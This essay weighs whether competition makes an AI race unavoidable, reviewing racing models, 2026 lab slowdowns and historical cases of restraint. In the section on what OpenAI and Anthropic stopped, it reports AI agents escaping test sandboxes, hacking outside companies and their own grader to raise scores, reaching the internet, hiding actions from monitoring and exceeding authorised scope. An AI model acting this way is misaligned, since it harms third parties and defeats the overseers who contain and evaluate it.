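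In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a laggard sometimes races while the leader pauses. Rewards can also encourage restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions this bargain can hold without outside enforcement, because the leader can withhold its knowledge if the laggard breaks the deal.

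*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop, which makes stopping first riskier. Even when each firm can immediately see the other stop, they usually continue for longer than a firm with no serious rival would. In one example, a firm with no serious rival would stop after about 1.9 time units, while two competing firms could continue for up to 3.5, when the hazard would be nearly twice as high. They stop by then because each knows that the other would see it stop and then prefer to stop too. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain.

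Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will race whatever happens. In a simplified version where the danger already justifies stopping, firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

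### Racing while expecting to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He considers two players that are close to being able to deploy AGI. If a player deploys an AGI worth *V*, there is a probability *π* that it is safe. Otherwise both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. Deploying costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

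- first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. Being first is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/*π*, however terrible ruin would be. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a player there deploys despite expecting to lose by it.

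For example, let *π* be 0.8, *D* be 100 and *I* be 1. The suicide region then runs from *V* = 1.25 to *V* = 26.25. If *V* is 20, the first player expects to lose 5 and the second expects to lose 20, so each would rather be first. If ruin were ten times as bad, the lower limit would still be 1.25, but the upper limit would rise to about 251.

The ruin term cancels because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If neither deployed, neither would lose anything. This makes the situation a trust dilemma: at a *V* of 20, a player that was sure its rival would wait should wait too, because 0 is better than −5. The ruin term also cancels in Abraham and colleagues' model when the rival has already accelerated.

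Waiting together would also give safety research more time. In Tan's model, the probability of safe deployment, *π*, rises with research time, and in this example deployment has a positive expected value once *π* passes about 0.84. Raising *π* from 0.8 to that level would add about 15 percent to the research time the players had already spent. By racing, they would accept an expected loss that this fairly short joint delay could turn into a gain.

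Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one and take the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is reasonable if a rival is about to deploy and nothing can stop it, but less convincing for the preceding years, when each side can still influence what the other will do. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could help during those years, because a player that knew its rival was years from deploying would have time to be careful. Near the end, though, a laggard might learn from monitoring that it was about to lose and deploy an unsafe system first.

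He also adds a case in which fear of disaster speeds up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. With *D* at 100, it gains an extra 10 from going first because it keeps the rival from doing so. This gain grows with *D*, so the more a player fears disaster, the more reason it has to go first. Two players can each believe their own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

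### Why do the models disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how much a lead is worth and whether the contest ever ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no breakthrough ends it, so a rival can always respond to a firm that cheats. In Tan's model, the first player to build safe AGI leaves the other with nothing and can't be punished afterwards. Abraham and colleagues' model falls between the two, with AGI having some chance of arriving each round. When that chance is 10 percent, mutual restraint in the earlier example needs a *c* of only 0.24. When it is 90 percent, restraint needs 2.16, almost as much as in a single choice. Repetition helps most while AGI is far off, so agreements may be easiest to sustain when politicians see the least need for them.

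The models also differ on how rivals would react to a serious accident that fell short of catastrophe. Tan argues that it wouldn't deter them, because the winner would still take everything. In the other two models, an accident that convinced both sides the danger was higher could shift them from racing to the range where restraint is stable, though they might still not trust each other enough to choose restraint.

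All of these models have two players. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, but only if each sees immediately when another stops. When firms can hide their progress, each extra rival is another that might cheat. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all four do is 66 percent.

These models, like Roussel and colleagues', also treat each player as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' development, which describes the United States poorly. A government can't promise that its successor will keep a deal or carry out a threat to race forever. Companies have a similar problem when their boards replace a chief executive or their investors lose patience.

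In these models, both players usually agree about how dangerous AI is, but real developers disagree, and the more optimistic one can decide the outcome. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if one firm thinks the hazard is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.3, the second expects to gain by racing even if the first is willing to pace. Better evidence about the danger might therefore encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would, provided it persuaded the more optimistic firm.

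That evidence is mostly missing. Nobody has measured the hazard or knows the level of capability at which it begins. Pacing depends on both firms knowing that level. If they estimated it too high, they could keep to the same speed, confirm that neither had cheated, and still be heading for a disaster.

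## Has competition overridden the laboratories' own restraint?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work, although neither knew how capable a system has to be before it can cause a catastrophe. If the inevitability claim is right, such slowdowns shouldn't happen or shouldn't last. A firm that is better off racing whatever its rivals do has no reason to slow down alone. If it slows down anyway, it should lose customers, staff or investors until it speeds up again or falls behind. And if the replacement premise holds, a rival will take over from any firm that steps back, so the frontier should keep advancing about as fast as before.

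### Why the laboratories joined the race

Elon Musk started xAI because he thought someone would build the technology anyway, much the same reason Sam Altman had given him in 2015 for founding OpenAI. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he registered xAI as a company the same month. That July he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it and try to make it good.

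In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values and cared about safety, if that project came close to AGI first. It worried that a race in the last stage of AGI development would leave too little time for safety precautions. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so that condition could soon be met, but OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

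Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to be careful too. For example, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

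Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

Three of the leading developers exist partly because their founders expected someone else to build powerful AI. That supports the replacement premise, although here the founders started new competitors before any existing one had dropped out. It is weaker evidence about what a laboratory does once its own systems start to frighten the people who run it.

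### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards dangerous models need. A new clause allowed the company to adjust, and potentially lower, its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

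Anthropic went further with the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise, made in the first version in 2023, to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Both changes fit a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would have no reason to make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, except perhaps to look responsible.

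Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable". But Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in the same week that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

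Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't believe Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The company's published position gave him some grounds for this, because an offer to stop if everyone else does doesn't require Anthropic to do anything while others continue.

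Anthropic was more cautious in practice than in its policy, though. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his account is right, Anthropic started holding the model back in the same month that it withdrew its promise to delay.

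### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. To try to raise their test scores, they broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Between then and the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic held back important work at least five times.

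| Company and date | Trigger | What it held back | Length | Visible commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | No figure |
| Anthropic, August | Claude had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | None |
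| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved | Sales of that model |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None so far |

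*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety along with its August pause. OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During this second pause, the company had teams of agents attack its own defences. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly by using previously unknown software flaws.

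OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. In an earlier pilot review, outside evaluators had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The pause produced useful security work, and OpenAI alone decided when that work was sufficient.

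Even an 11-day pause costs money. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion on research compute this year, leaving all of it idle for 11 days would waste about $750 million. The real loss was presumably smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and the chips could do other work.

The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. A company that cared only about beating its rivals might have released the model with a warning. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so it seems to have lost weeks of sales but kept its place at the frontier.

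Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting of the five because Amodei says that no security incident caused it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is shifting technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work. It has moved dozens so far and is moving more than 100 others.

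Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). He still described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, a full six-week stop would use up nearly half of its lead.

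Anthropic also began an experiment with its newest models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer, including Anthropic, wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic waits voluntarily. The gap is a rough sign of how much competition still limits the company's restraint.

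### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July, employees of the leading laboratories had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all of them worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that Amodei was one of them.

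OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. It promised to contribute to government-led work on the necessary tools.

By the time of his September essay, Amodei thought that point had come. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

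He also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't carry out plans or deceive people well enough to teach researchers much about these dangers. Studying them to make later systems safe, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much more useful to study, and he believed that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

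His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progress can go unchecked. Amodei says that some of this coordination raises legal problems and needs government support.
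3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should also voluntarily start setting standards together, because laws take time.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no pledge. He later said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook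 India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. None of the three promised to train models more slowly, and American officials opposed the idea.

On 30 November OpenAI made a different proposal. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted developers to agree to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence could be, and to raise the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

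OpenAI proposed using perplexity to help decide where the limits should be. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the loss that scaling laws track, so it also falls as training compute grows. OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive, and it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. If other developers published the same figures, each could notice sooner when another sped up. But developers can't tell from a smooth fall in perplexity which dangerous abilities a model has gained.

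### Did the evaluators arrive?

On 15 October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories that the two organizations agreed on in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

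Competition still limits what the evaluators see. Anthropic generally withholds its models' designs from them because they may also work for other companies and could leak the information. Another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie.

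OpenAI was slower, signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

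In October OpenAI had also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees are afraid to talk, an evaluator could miss a lot even with full access to documents.

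Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo does this kind of work and has an interest in seeing it grow, but influence on decisions is a sensible test. None of the published arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run.

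### Did rivals gain?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI's pause clearly didn't stop other laboratories from releasing frontier models. But developers plan and train such models over months, so an 11-day pause at OpenAI can't explain much of their success.

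There is little sign that investors punished either company. In November OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a much higher valuation than in the spring. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced its delay. Tech Trenches cautions that funds which track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused.

Customers had little reason to leave, because the companies mostly held back work that customers never see. Anthropic paused the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, but it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its delay to pretraining would hurt Anthropic only if it held up a model in 2027, so nobody can yet say whether rivals gained from it.

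The record therefore contradicts the simplest prediction, that no firm will slow down alone. It hardly tests whether a firm that slows down will suffer, because the longest stop in training, at least six weeks, was about as long as ordinary delays at software companies, and all five measures left most of the company's work running.

### Caution, liability or strategy?

At least three of the five measures followed incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. It would be strange for a company to keep training an agent that was breaking out of containment. A careful lawyer might also have recommended the pauses, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry.

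This explanation doesn't require any of the executives to care about humanity as a whole. It is still a problem for the dominance premise, which assumes that a firm gains more from going faster than it loses from going too fast. For 11 days in September, that apparently wasn't true. A danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as a small chance of losing control of a future system, might not lead to the same restraint, because it lacks the victims and headlines that an attack on a real company produces.

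The delay that Anthropic announced in November fits this explanation less well, since it had no such trigger. Critics have offered another explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slower race. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks the answer is regulation and that the decision should not be left to the leading company.

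Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, distrusts the regulator too. He calls it the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker, and complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also argues that rules aimed only at laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents write them and shut others out.

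Tech Trenches raises the more basic question of whether outsiders can know that Anthropic delayed anything. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the October prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that the company delayed something. He objects that the company described the same fact as a business risk before the sale and as leadership on safety afterwards.

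The charge of self-interest has some force, but it doesn't settle whether the restraint is real. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader will pause under conditions in which a laggard won't, because the leader is likely to win anyway. A sincere leader and a calculating one might therefore make the same short pause. Some of Amodei's proposals are also odd choices for a company that wants only to protect its position. He wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and developers to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. Those measures would bind Anthropic as well. But large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so the rules could still favor Anthropic, as the critics say, even if that isn't Amodei's motive.

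Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would persuade him. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, competition is preventing one. If he wouldn't, because he wants the medical and economic benefits or trusts his company's methods, then Anthropic would keep building even without a rival.

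January may be a better test of whether a laboratory will hold back under competition. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay pretraining again if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. Anthropic was near the front when it first delayed, for six weeks, and it lost part of its lead. A second delay could come when Google or OpenAI was already ahead and shareholders were watching the share price every day, and no developer has yet slowed down in that position.

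## Have rivals ever left a powerful technology unbuilt?

The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted a few weeks each, too short to show whether restraint can survive years of rivalry. Older technologies have longer records. If competition always overrides restraint, there should be no cases in which rivals saw that a valuable technology was within reach and chose not to build it.

### Who has looked for such cases?

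Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has the longest list of possible cases. He has said that it has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken*, his 2022 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a planned Soviet computer network.

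Some of these cases look like something other than restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also lists the Pentagon's decision in the early 1990s to end its Strategic Computing programme, the American answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The programme had tried to build machines that think, but its money went to applied computing instead, and there's little sign that anyone feared it would succeed.

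AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It looks for actors who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them, such as risks to distant people. This excludes loss of interest and lack of profit. It also excludes self-protection, the motive that matters most in a trust dilemma, so a government that gave up superintelligence for fear of losing control wouldn't count.

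Researchers disagree about why the United States ended Excalibur, a plan for X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts it on a separate list of cases that concern for others doesn't explain. Maas attributes the decision to worries about risk and treaty commitments. The lasers also performed badly in tests, which may be enough to explain why the project ended.

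Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts slowing a technology as well as stopping it. Her examples include vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She says US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also argues that economic forces are often weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists them. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

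None of these researchers chose cases at random, so we can't use their lists to estimate how often rivals hold back. AI Impacts, for example, found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, then picked promising ones. Maas thinks the lists probably undercount restraint, because people remember failed arms control and forget weapons that nobody built. That's plausible, but it's also easy to pad such a list with ideas that would never have worked, so a few well-documented cases are more useful than 160 doubtful ones.

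### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off.

On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National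 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. These required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous work and, for some experiments, bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

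The scientists had something to lose by waiting. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and bacteria with human genes were soon making insulin. But a seven-month pause set each laboratory back only slightly, and the NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that even companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. The researchers also had a selfish reason to be careful. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg as recalling that they feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

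Within a few years, experience had convinced scientists that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. Berg told a television interviewer in 1977 that the pause had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations. Asilomar is a good precedent for slowing a technology's development, but it is a poor one for leaving superintelligence unbuilt because the biologists never meant to give their technology up. Their rules also didn't stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

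### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nobody has since produced good evidence of a cloned human baby, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, but the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Grace cites human cloning and genetic modification as evidence that countries can show similar restraint without an explicit agreement, even with technology that she thinks would make them more competitive.

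In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made it a specific crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no sign that he started a pregnancy.

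This counts somewhat against the replacement premise, because no race began even after someone defied the restraint and someone else in a rival country was willing to follow. But there was little to gain. Few people want a clone, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Scientists don't know how to produce smarter people, and a government that wanted them would have to wait twenty years for the first to grow up.

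The restraint may also be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and Sam Altman was among its backers.

### The bomb

The clearest failure began in March 1946, when an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

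The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its atomic bombs before the Baruch Plan's international controls took effect. Negotiations dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The UN's atomic energy commission closed in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

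Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so for him the Baruch Plan meant stopping before he had caught up, in return for a promise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, one of which concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. American motives weren't pure either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the years from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can also be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

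BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* gives two conditions that help proposals for international control of a technology get a hearing. The technology has to be spectacularly disruptive, and people have to feel that international affairs are in crisis. Both conditions held when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, but the plan still failed.

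Efforts to limit the spread of the bomb did much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and its government prepared to hand over power. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. These states gave up something valuable, but many had a substitute or a stronger ally pressing them to stop.

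The superpowers also accepted some limits on their own nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the air, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, so it cut fallout without ending the development of new warheads. France and China didn't join, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Hatz summarises one account in which the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the weapons.

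If states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and nine states have arsenals now, about three quarters of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is a good result for slowing the spread of a weapon that already exists. But a single developer could build the first superintelligence, so persuading three quarters of developers to give up would not be enough to prevent it.

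### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering involves the largest sums of any of these cases. No country has tried using aircraft to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, although the direct cost would be $1 billion to $10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the benefit to the world at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

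Resistance to geoengineering began with a taboo on publishing about it. Only one or two papers appeared each year before 2006, when the atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers have since planned two outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles, one British and one at Harvard, and abandoned both. Environmental groups campaigned against such trials, and most climate scientists oppose the technology, so it attracts little public money. AI Impacts thinks that large countries won't deploy it without outdoor trials to measure the risks, which means that opponents can prevent deployment by blocking research.

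These estimates come from researchers who think geoengineering is much less risky than unchecked warming, and many climate scientists would dispute that. The incentive is also smaller than the headline figure. AI Impacts puts a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. A threatened coastal city can also build a sea wall for the same money or less. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* lists uncertainty about who could capture the value, which left it unclear whether the real incentive was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion, as the biggest reason to doubt its own case studies. Those also cover nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

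People have started to test the limits on this technology too. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. In response, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. In 2025 a British government agency began funding small outdoor trials.

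### Five features compared

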